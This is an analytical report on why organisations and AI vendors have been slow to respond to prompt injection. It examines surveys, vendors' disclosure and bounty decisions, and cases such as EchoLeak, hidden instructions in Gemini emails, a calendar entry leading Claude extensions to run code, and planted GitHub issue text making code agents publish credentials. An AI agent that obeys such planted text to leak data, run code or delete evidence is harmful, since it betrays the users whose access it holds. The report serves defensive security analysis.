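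The ratings are opinions rather than test results, and the low ones may show that respondents understand the problem. A web firewall works best on attacks with recognisable patterns, which planted text doesn't need to have. Text in an email also reaches an office assistant through the mailbox, so it may never pass through a firewall in front of the company's website. The 22% therefore measures confidence in one product that was not designed for this attack. Check Point sells its own web firewall and advertises it at the end of the report.

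Respondents also reported whether their security tools could automatically detect and block "malicious or manipulative prompts sent to AI services". Thirteen per cent said their tools could block them, 26% said their tools could only detect them and raise an alert, and 49% said their tools could do neither. But the wording also covers employees trying to jailbreak a chatbot, and a respondent might not count a malicious instruction in a supplier's invoice as a prompt sent to an AI service.

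Darktrace's figures are less directly about prompt injection. A formal AI policy might forbid staff to paste customer records into a chatbot but leave every agent exposed to planted text. Darktrace's respondents worried most about AI use exposing sensitive data (61%), breaching data security rules (56%) and involving misuse of AI tools (51%). Either prompt injection or a careless employee could cause any of these.

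### Where the 32% figure comes from

In April 2026, Darktrace wrote that nearly 62% of organisations had experienced an attack involving a deepfake (AI-generated video or audio that imitates a real person), compared with 32% "that reported an AI prompt injection attack". The article appeared again in September on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The article opens with a Darktrace survey of more than 1,500 professionals and cites no other source for the two percentages, so readers would naturally assume they came from that survey.

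They almost certainly come from Gartner, which published the same pair of figures in September 2025. Gartner's survey was about a fifth of the size and finished roughly five months before Darktrace's began. Gartner also worded the finding differently, saying that 32% of the leaders reported "an attack on AI applications that leveraged the application prompt" in the previous 12 months.

That category is wider than prompt injection through an email or document. Gartner's example is attackers who write prompts to make chatbots produce biased or malicious output, which could describe a stranger typing into a customer service chatbot. Infosecurity Magazine's *Deepfake Attacks Hit Two-Thirds of Businesses* reports that the category includes prompt injection.

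Gartner also doesn't say in its announcement whether an attack had to succeed to count, so a company that saw someone try to make its chatbot swear could reasonably have answered yes. About 97 of 302 security leaders reported some kind of attack through an AI application's prompt between the spring of 2024 and the spring of 2025. This doesn't establish that a third of organisations have lost data to prompt injection, or that the rate in 2026 is 32%.

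### What counts as an incident

Check Point reports that 54% of organisations have confirmed at least one AI-related security incident. The most common kinds were employees using AI tools without approval (41%), attackers using AI-generated content, such as fraudulent emails (37%), and sensitive data leaking to or through AI services (32%). A company could be counted in the 54% because an employee asked an unapproved chatbot to improve a letter. A company with no AI of its own could also be counted if a criminal used AI to write it a convincing email.

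NeuralTrust asked more specifically about incidents related to agents, and 19.5% of respondents, or 32 organisations, reported one. Its chart of incident types shows prompt injection at 68% and is labelled as covering all 164 respondents. That can't be right, because 68% of 164 is about 112 organisations, far more than reported any incident. If the percentage refers only to the 32, about 22 organisations reported prompt injection, or 13% of the sample.

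Twenty-two would still be notable, given how few confirmed losses researchers have found. But NeuralTrust uses "incident", "event" and "breach" for the same answers, and the survey question was only about a "security incident". Teams might have counted attacks they blocked, or tests in which they tricked their own agent.

According to Proofpoint's headline, half of organisations had AI incidents "despite having AI security controls in place". That figure covers only organisations with controls. Across the whole sample, 42% reported an incident, and a merely "suspicious" one could count. If 63% of all respondents had controls and half of those had an incident, that group makes up 31.5 of the 42 percentage points. The other 10.5 points come from the 37% without controls, so about 28% of that group had an incident.

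Organisations with controls therefore reported incidents more often than those without. Controls may help a company notice incidents it would otherwise have missed, and companies that use AI heavily may have both more controls and more incidents, so the pattern doesn't show that controls cause incidents. A high number of reported incidents can be a sign of a more watchful security team, since a team that logs nothing will have very little to report.

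### Unawareness, disbelief and inaction

A security team that leaves its agents exposed may never have heard of prompt injection, may doubt that the attack matters, or may accept the danger but not have acted on it. The remedies differ, since training would mainly help teams that don't know about the risk.

Lack of awareness explains the data poorly, at least among large organisations. Thurner and colleagues' participants raised prompt injection themselves, and 58% of NeuralTrust's respondents picked it from a list of six risks. But NeuralTrust describes its sample as companies with more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue, and Darktrace surveyed organisations with at least 500 staff. Neither sample would include a small building firm whose only office manager uses an AI assistant with access to her email, and nobody at such a firm may have heard of the attack.

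People can also know the name of an attack without understanding how it works. One engineer who uses LLMs every day told Thurner and colleagues, "I don't fully understand LLMs". In a Darktrace survey, insufficient knowledge and skills rated highest among obstacles to defending against AI-powered threats, averaging 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5. The differences were small, though, as the lowest-rated obstacles averaged 2.95. The question was also about attackers who use AI, and a team could understand that threat well while knowing little about prompt injection.

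The surveys are worse at showing whether people doubt the threat. None reports whether respondents expect prompt injection to harm their own organisation. NeuralTrust states that most organisations without an incident expect one within 18 months, but gives no percentage. Darktrace's respondents ranked lack of recognition by management joint last among the obstacles, which suggests that few leaders dismiss AI-powered threats. However, that obstacle's score had risen from 2.61 to 2.95 in a year, and again the question was not about prompt injection.

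Some security specialists accept that the attack is real but doubt that it needs its own category of defence. Ryan Kalember, Proofpoint's chief strategy officer, argued in April 2026 against treating AI as "a novel threat category" and recommended applying proven controls to what AI can touch, run and log in to. In 2025, Gartner similarly recommended strengthening core controls and adding targeted measures for each risk, although 67% of the leaders it surveyed thought the new risks demanded significant changes.

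This position is compatible with David C's advice to limit what an agent can do. A team that follows that advice might have no prompt injection filter and no controls labelled as AI-specific, so it would look inactive in NeuralTrust's survey. If its agents can't reach private data or send anything out, the team may be safer than one that bought a filter and gave its agent access to everything.

By June 2026, Gartner (2026) listed prompt injection as one of four critical threats where attackers have a significant advantage, along with deepfakes, attacks on AI applications and attacks through software suppliers. It recommended filtering inputs, monitoring agents for abnormal behaviour and testing for prompt injection during development. The list reflects its analysts' judgement and doesn't measure what security teams believe, but large companies that buy Gartner's advice will find it harder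 to say they didn't know about the threat.

The data best fit the explanation that organisations know about the danger but haven't fully acted on it. In NeuralTrust's survey, 75% of respondents had at least partial controls for agents, and 52% of Check Point's respondents were increasing their AI security budgets. But when Check Point asked about investment priorities, more respondents put finding unapproved AI tools (31%) or using AI to automate the SOC (25%) first than chose defence against adversarial attacks (19%). The surveys don't show whether that order was a mistake, since an organisation can't protect agents it doesn't know it has.

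It is harder to tell whether teams have been slow, because a single survey captures one moment. Darktrace has asked a similar question for three years. The share of respondents who felt inadequately prepared for AI-powered threats fell from 60% in 2024 to 45% in 2025, and was 46% in the 2026 edition. The share with a formal AI policy fell slightly from 2025 to 2026. In September, Proofpoint (2026) reported that concern about the security of generative AI among the chief information security officers it surveyed had risen by 18 percentage points to 78%.

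Rising concern and stalled preparation are consistent with security teams being slow, but these figures don't measure the pace of their response. They come from different groups answering different questions, and none is specifically about prompt injection. The surveys that did mention it finished by early 2026, before Zenity demonstrated attacks on five browser agents that August and before Proofpoint found criminals advertising tools for prompt injection. Measuring the pace would require asking the same organisations, a year apart, what their agents can read and do, and what has changed since the last survey.

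## Explanations for the slow response, tested against the record

Surveys can show that a company knows about prompt injection and has still left an agent exposed, but not why. People who work on the problem variously blame the way vendors handle reports, gaps in the CVE catalogue, complacency, commercial pressure and years of exaggerated warnings. Some of these explanations can be tested against documents, such as vendors' replies to researchers, their advisories and their rules for bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws). Most of these documents come from companies that make agents, so they are better evidence about vendors' product security staff than about their customers' security teams.

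### When a report does not count as a flaw

For most software flaws, a researcher reports the problem, the vendor reproduces it, rates its severity and releases a fix, and customers install the update. This routine depends on agreement about what the software should have done. tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026) argues that AI features lack such a standard. If a feature's specification is to respond helpfully, a researcher who gets an unhelpful response may have found only something the model has always done, and it may not happen again on a second attempt. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) observes that AI flaws often fall outside traditional threat models (descriptions of the attacks a product should withstand). That makes them harder to classify, report and repair.

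Microsoft has tried to use consequences to decide which prompt injections count as vulnerabilities and how severe they are. In its severity rules, it rates an injection "critical" if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click on something, the rating drops to "important". Under these rules, getting a service to reveal its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) is not a vulnerability.

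The security engineer John Russell reported four problems in Copilot, including prompt injections that exposed the system prompt and a way around limits on file uploads. Microsoft closed the cases, saying they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", according to HackingPassion. TecnetOne reports that Microsoft gave as its reasons that the effects stayed within the user's own session and that nobody gained unauthorised access to data. Russell replied that the weakness couldn't be inherent in language models, because Anthropic's Claude rejected the same inputs. That is a good argument that Microsoft could do better, but it doesn't show who would be harmed. Microsoft seems to have applied its own rules consistently.

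Google's refusal to fix a flaw in Gemini is harder to defend. Viktor Markopoulos of the security company FireTail found that Gemini would follow instructions hidden from users in emails and calendar invitations. He told Google in September 2025, according to Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini*. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google's answer that the attack "can only result in social engineering" (deceiving a person) and that a fix "would not make our users less prone to such attacks."

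Google is partly right, because a criminal can also put a false warning in an ordinary email, and a user who believes a warning in a summary may believe one there too. But users can't be suspicious of text they can't see, and they may trust a warning more when it appears in their own assistant's summary. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* adds that hidden instructions could make an agent send out inbox data, which wouldn't require deceiving the user. ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the attack when FireTail tried it, so some protection was evidently possible.

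In other refusals, the vendor argues that the user accepted the risk. In 2025 the security company Tenable reported in *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* that planted text could reach GitHub Copilot Chat through a file name. According to the report, the vendor did not consider this a security issue because Workspace Trust, a feature that asks developers whether they trust the contents of a folder, should mitigate it. But developers often work on projects to which strangers have contributed, and few are likely to check every file name before they answer.

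Anthropic gave a similar reason in February 2026 for declining to fix a flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, which are add-ons for Claude. LayerX had found that a single calendar entry could lead Claude to run an attacker's code on the user's computer. It gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0 and estimated that more than 10,000 active users could be affected. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that Anthropic said the flaw "falls outside our current threat model" because users had deliberately installed the tools and allowed them to run without asking. They had, but agreeing to let Claude run code for them did not mean agreeing to let anyone who sent them an invitation choose the code. Hardy's compiler similarly used authority it held for one purpose to do something else.

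Despite these refusals, vendors do accept some prompt injection reports. Microsoft rated EchoLeak critical, and OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists two attacks that qualify for payment: an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and one that sends a summary of someone's email to an attacker. According to SecurityWeek, Google offers up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in its main products, and up to $15,000 for stealing sensitive data. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that the program excludes jailbreaks because they typically affect only the user's own session and duplicates are hard to identify.

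The routine fits prompt injection worst at its last step, closing the case. Zenity reported an attack on agents built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making custom assistants, and Microsoft fixed it in April 2025. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) points out that researchers had used the same basic method against Copilot at Black Hat the year before. The fix stopped the attack as Zenity had described it, but Zenity warned that classifiers and lists of forbidden text were not enough.

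Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish security vulnerabilities, which require a fix, from "abuse risks", which are often inherent in a useful feature and need continuing protection. Prompt injection resembles both, because it can cause the same loss as a vulnerability but works through a useful feature, the agent's ability to read. A team whose procedures recognise only vulnerabilities will close the report after each fix and assign nobody to the remaining risk. The documents support this explanation well for vendors, but they don't show how often the same thing happens inside the companies that buy agents.

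### Three code agents, three bounties and no CVE

Customers can't respond to a flaw that nobody tells them about. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes how attackers could make three agents used in software projects reveal their owners' credentials. Guan, a security researcher, found the flaw in Anthropic's agent himself, then tested the other two with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University.

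The agents run in GitHub Actions, a service that runs jobs automatically when something happens in a repository, such as a stranger filing an issue. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks proposed changes for security problems. Google's Gemini CLI Action works on issues, and GitHub's Copilot Agent writes code for issues that someone assigns to it. All three read text that outsiders could write and could run commands where they could access credentials. The planted text made them publish those credentials on GitHub itself, so the attacker didn't need a server to receive them.

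A stranger could start the attack on the Anthropic and Google agents just by submitting text. With Copilot, someone on the project had to assign the issue to the agent, but that person could not see the planted text. GitHub had also added three extra safeguards against credential theft to Copilot, and Guan bypassed all of them.

According to *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), Guan reported the first flaw to Anthropic in October 2025. When Anthropic asked whether the method could also steal credentials, he showed that it could. In November the company raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid him. GitHub first closed his report on Copilot as a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan then used Copilot's code to show that its designers had meant to prevent this kind of theft, and GitHub reopened the report and paid him in March 2026.

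| Agent | Vendor's assessment | Bounty | Change after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Critical, 9.4 out of 10 | $100 | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | Accepted as a valid report | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the prompt |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Known architectural limitation | $500 | Said it was exploring further restrictions |

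SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that all three companies confirmed the findings. But Google didn't change its agent's tools, and Guan believed a revised attack would still work against Anthropic's agent, although he hadn't tried to defeat the fix completely. Anthropic's documentation now warns that its agent "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted contributions. That rules out contributions from strangers, which most need a security review.

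When Lyons published her article on 15 April 2026, none of the companies had assigned a CVE or issued a public advisory, and none answered her questions. Guan told her he knew that some users had pinned a vulnerable version, setting their projects to stay on one release so that updates couldn't break anything. Without an advisory, he said, "those users may never know they are vulnerable".

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVE although customers had nothing to install. In 2026 it did the same for three more flaws in Copilot products. VPNCentral's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaws That Could Expose Sensitive Data* lists all three with "No action required". Oddly, users who had pinned Anthropic's agent had no CVE entry to look up, even though they did have something to change.

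A CVE might have helped less than this suggests. An entry normally lists the version that fixes the flaw, but blocking a single command had not fixed this one. Copilot Agent runs on GitHub's infrastructure, so customers could not have updated it. By default, GitHub also withholds secrets from jobs started when outsiders propose changes from their own copies of a project. Guan writes that some projects override this setting but doesn't estimate how many. The most useful notice would have told owners to reduce the agent's permissions, and an advisory without a CVE could have done that equally well.

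Tracking had improved by August, at least for some flaws. At the Black Hat conference, the security company Novee presented attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that could begin with a single untrusted GitHub issue (Underhill, 2026, *Black Hat 2026*). PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* lists two CVEs for that research. These CVEs may reflect the type of flaw more than a change of policy, because some of the failures were in conventional parts of the software, such as the isolation around the agent, which fit the CVE catalogue better than a model's tendency to follow instructions from untrusted sources.

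The number of reports has also been rising quickly. tianpan.co cites figures for 2025 from HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for others. Prompt injection findings rose by 540% and the number of programmes that cover AI by 270%, so findings per programme grew by a factor of about

$$\frac{1+5.4}{1+2.7} \approx 1.7$$

Neither percentage comes with the number it started from, so the increase in work could be large or small.

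Vendors didn't always tell customers about serious flaws, but it is less certain whether customers would have acted sooner if told. Cline took 39 days to act on a direct report about its own agent, so missing CVEs can't explain every delay.

### Normalisation of deviance

In December 2025 Johann Rehberger published the essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. The phrase comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who used it to explain NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Seals on the shuttle's boosters had been damaged on earlier flights, but those flights returned safely, and managers came to treat the damage as acceptable.

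Rehberger sees the same process in companies that let a model's unreliable output trigger consequential actions. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they relax their precautions or stop having a person check. Willison (2025) quotes his conclusion that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security."

Suppose a company's agent reads 10,000 emails from outsiders in a year and leaks nothing. If only two of those emails contained planted instructions, the agent's resistance was tested twice, not 10,000 times. If each attack had an independent 30% chance of working, the agent had a 49% chance of getting through the year without a leak. A clean record is therefore good evidence that attacks have been rare, but very weak evidence of what will happen when they become common.

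Some evidence fits Rehberger's account. The manager who told Thurner and colleagues how people skip one review, then another, was describing this drift. Anthropic's switch to auto mode as the default in Claude Code, which leaves much of the approving to a classifier, fits less well because Anthropic replaced a safeguard instead of letting it lapse. Willison (2026) writes that Anthropic is putting "a great deal of faith" in auto mode, but Anthropic tested it before relying on it, and the classifier may be a stronger check than people who approve hundreds of requests a day.

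The analogy also doesn't fit many companies. NASA's engineers drifted away from a standard they had for the seals, but these companies never had a standard for what an agent may read and do. Their problem is closer to the lack of formal testing that Check Point found.

The normalisation of deviance explanation therefore rests on the informed opinion of someone who has found a great many of these flaws. Nobody appears to have done the study needed to test it, which would follow the same organisations over time to see whether their checks become looser after months without incidents and stricter after an incident.

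### Commercial pressure and unclear ownership

Another explanation is that companies adopt agents faster than anyone can secure them. Participants in the SOC interviews described strong pressure to use language models. The Decoder published an opinion similar to this explanation in its coverage of LayerX's calendar attack, under a heading about agents that "keep choosing power over safety".

The best documented case comes from a vendor. In November 2025 Google released Antigravity, a programming tool based on code licensed from Windsurf as part of a deal worth about $2.4 billion. Rehberger had reported flaws in Windsurf's own product that May. *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, shows that Antigravity had several of the same flaws, including ways to steal data through planted text. Antigravity also gave users no way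 to approve calls to connected MCP tools.

Google then published a list of "known issues" that included using prompt injection to steal data and run an attacker's code. Willison (2025) explains that researchers could therefore no longer earn a bounty for reporting these issues, although Google said it was working on fixes. Another researcher writes in *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025) that he was told his finding was expected behaviour or a known issue, and out of scope. The known issue Google pointed him to had a somewhat different effect from the one he had reported.

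Rehberger's "personal guess" is that the release caught Google's security team off guard. This would fit the explanation well, but he says he is an outsider. The documents establish that flaws reported to another company in May were in Google's Antigravity in November, but not whether Google's security team didn't know about them, knew and was overruled, or agreed that the product could ship with them. Google was able to fix the product. CyberScoop reports that the company patched a later Antigravity flaw, found by Pillar Security, that combined prompt injection with the tool's permission to create files.

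Unclear ownership is a more specific explanation than pressure, and there is more evidence for it. Tenable first tried to contact GitHub about Copilot Chat on 9 July 2025. GitHub replied that reports had to go through HackerOne, which Tenable could not use. On 6 August Tenable noticed that the product's newly published code directed researchers to Microsoft instead. Microsoft opened a case the same day, but by then the flaw had gone unassessed for four weeks.

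LayerX and Anthropic disagreed about who should prevent LayerX's calendar attack. Anthropic compared the extensions to any third-party software that users choose to install. Roy Paz, who led LayerX's research, answered that AI companies encourage people to give agents deep access and then don't consider themselves responsible for the result. He called for a "shared responsibility" model that would state who secures each layer. Cloud computing companies have divided responsibility this way for years, but it is harder to do with an agent because an attack may succeed even when the model's developer, the connector's maker and the customer have each done their part properly.

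Unclear ownership can't explain every slow response either. Cline ran its own agent on its own repository with its own credentials, and was still slow. The claim that no team inside customers' organisations owns the model's behaviour is plausible but still an opinion, and none of the surveys asked respondents to name the person who decides what an agent may do.

### Pranks, marketing and discounted warnings

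The early public examples of prompt injection gave security staff little reason to worry. In 2022, strangers made a recruitment company's bot post nonsense, but nobody lost any data. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* describes some attacks as "absurdly obvious", such as asking for forbidden instructions as a story. Anyone who judged prompt injection by such examples could reasonably have seen it as an embarrassment for companies with chatbots rather than a security risk.

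Companies that sell protection have since made the opposite mistake. Vectra AI's *Prompt injection explained* says that critical CVEs in Microsoft Copilot, GitHub Copilot and the programming tool Cursor "demonstrate active production exploitation". A CVE records that a flaw exists but doesn't show that anyone has exploited it. The 9.3 score that the page gives for Microsoft Copilot is for EchoLeak, which Microsoft said nobody had exploited against customers. The page also lists attack success rates of 50% to 84% among its main points without naming a model, although rates for current models range from near zero to above 90% depending on the test.

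Severity scores are no easier to use. EchoLeak scored 9.3, and Microsoft called it critical and fixed it. Guan's attack on Claude Code Security Review scored 9.4, and Anthropic paid $100 for it. LayerX's calendar attack scored 10.0, and Anthropic declined to fix it. A security manager who sorts these flaws by score would rank them in the opposite order to how seriously the vendors seem to have taken them.

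This explanation has the least support, however. The exaggeration is well documented, but its supposed effect on security staff is not. Large majorities in the surveys said they were concerned about agents, and they would probably not have said so if they had learned to ignore the warnings. The pranks may have delayed attention in 2022 and 2023, when no comparable surveys existed. By 2026, poor marketing is more likely to lead teams to spend money on the wrong product.

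### The case for a low priority

Security teams may have been right to move slowly, although all these explanations assume they should have moved faster. A security team has limited time, and its job is to prevent losses. Researchers have published many demonstrations of prompt injection but documented very few confirmed losses. When Novee's attacks on coding agents became public in August 2026, PointGuard AI reported that no one had confirmed widespread exploitation. The planted text that researchers have found on the web is mostly crude. Meanwhile, ordinary flaws and stolen passwords regularly cause breaches, and even in the Cline incident the attacker got in with a key that staff had failed to revoke.

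The argument is easy to put in numbers. The yearly value of a precaution is roughly the reduction in the probability of a loss, multiplied by the size of the loss:

$$V = \Delta p \times L$$

Suppose a company can spend a month either patching ordinary software or restricting its agents. Patching would cut the chance of a £1 million breach from 5% a year to 3%, which is worth £20,000 a year. Restricting the agents would cut the chance of an equally costly breach from 0.5% a year to 0.1%, which is worth £4,000 a year. The company should patch its software first, even if its managers have read many alarming articles about agents.

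Waiting has had other advantages. Newer models often resist planted text better than their predecessors, so some customers became safer just by accepting an upgrade. A company that bought a filter in 2024 may have paid for protection that a better model has since made unnecessary or a trained attacker can now bypass. Many organisations had no agents in production until recently, so until then they were right to do nothing about prompt injection.

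The case for low priority is therefore strong for the period up to about 2025, but it depends on $\Delta p$ and $L$ staying small. Both can change without a decision by the security team. Connectors gain new tools after a company approves them, and Underhill reports that criminals have begun to develop injection tools aimed at agents. In the example, if new access raises the possible loss through the agents to £10 million, restricting them becomes worth £40,000 and should come first. Any increase of more than five times would reverse the order.

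The small number of confirmed losses is also weaker evidence of low risk than it looks, because a successful attack may leave little trace. CyberScoop, reporting on LayerX's attack on Claude's browser extension, wrote that defenders "often have nothing obviously malicious to detect" and that an attacker can have the agent delete emails and other evidence. If victims discovered a theft and traced it to planted text one time in twenty, ten independent thefts would have a 60% chance of producing no confirmed case. This doesn't show that any thefts have gone undetected, and a security team can't set priorities by imagining them. But the team needs the logs David C recommends before it concludes that no thefts are happening.

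The best reply is that changing course gets harder later. Guan's three agents were vulnerable because their makers had put untrusted text, powerful tools and credentials in the same place. Separating them is simple when a company is setting up an agent, and much harder once other work depends on the arrangement. Cline could remove its sorting agent within half an hour because the company could manage without it, but a company that has rebuilt its customer service around an agent with full access to its records can't remove that agent so quickly.

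This suggests that "priority" covers two decisions. It was often sensible to put off a special filter or a large project to defend against prompt injection, but it was unwise to give a new agent more access than it needed, since restricting access at the start would have taken little work and would also have limited the damage from mistakes and stolen keys. Willison, commenting on Rehberger's essay, wondered whether anyone would care about the problem without a headline-grabbing case of real economic harm. Waiting for such a case may be a reasonable response to other people's losses so far, but by the time one occurs, a company will have made most of its decisions about access.

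### What has changed

Security organisations recognised the danger early. OWASP ranked prompt injection first in its original list of risks for language model applications in 2023, and Vectra AI notes that it still ranks first, as LLM01. The ranking reflects experts' judgement rather than a count of incidents, but any security team that consulted this standard list has had a warning for three years.

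Official and industry guidance became more specific in December 2025. OWASP published a separate list of the main threats to agents that month, according to a summary on ai-security-platform.pages.dev. The same summary describes a preliminary draft from NIST, the American standards agency, on applying its general cybersecurity framework to AI. The draft gives each recommendation one of three priority levels, which overworked security teams need, and NIST accepted comments on it until 30 January 2026. It covers AI and cybersecurity broadly, including how attackers and defenders use AI, so prompt injection is only part of its subject. Also in December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's warning that there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection.

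OpenAI took a similar position in December 2025, when, according to Hive Security, it acknowledged that the way browsing agents work probably makes some injection attacks a permanent problem. Lockdown Mode, which began to reach ordinary ChatGPT users six months later, is consistent with that position because it limits the damage from an attack but does not guarantee that the model will recognise one.

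Vendors' responses to individual reports still vary widely. According to SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*, researchers at Adversa AI told xAI on 3 June 2026 that a web page could make its Grok assistant leak a user's data. They tried to reach the company twice more, but in August they had received no reply and the attack still worked.
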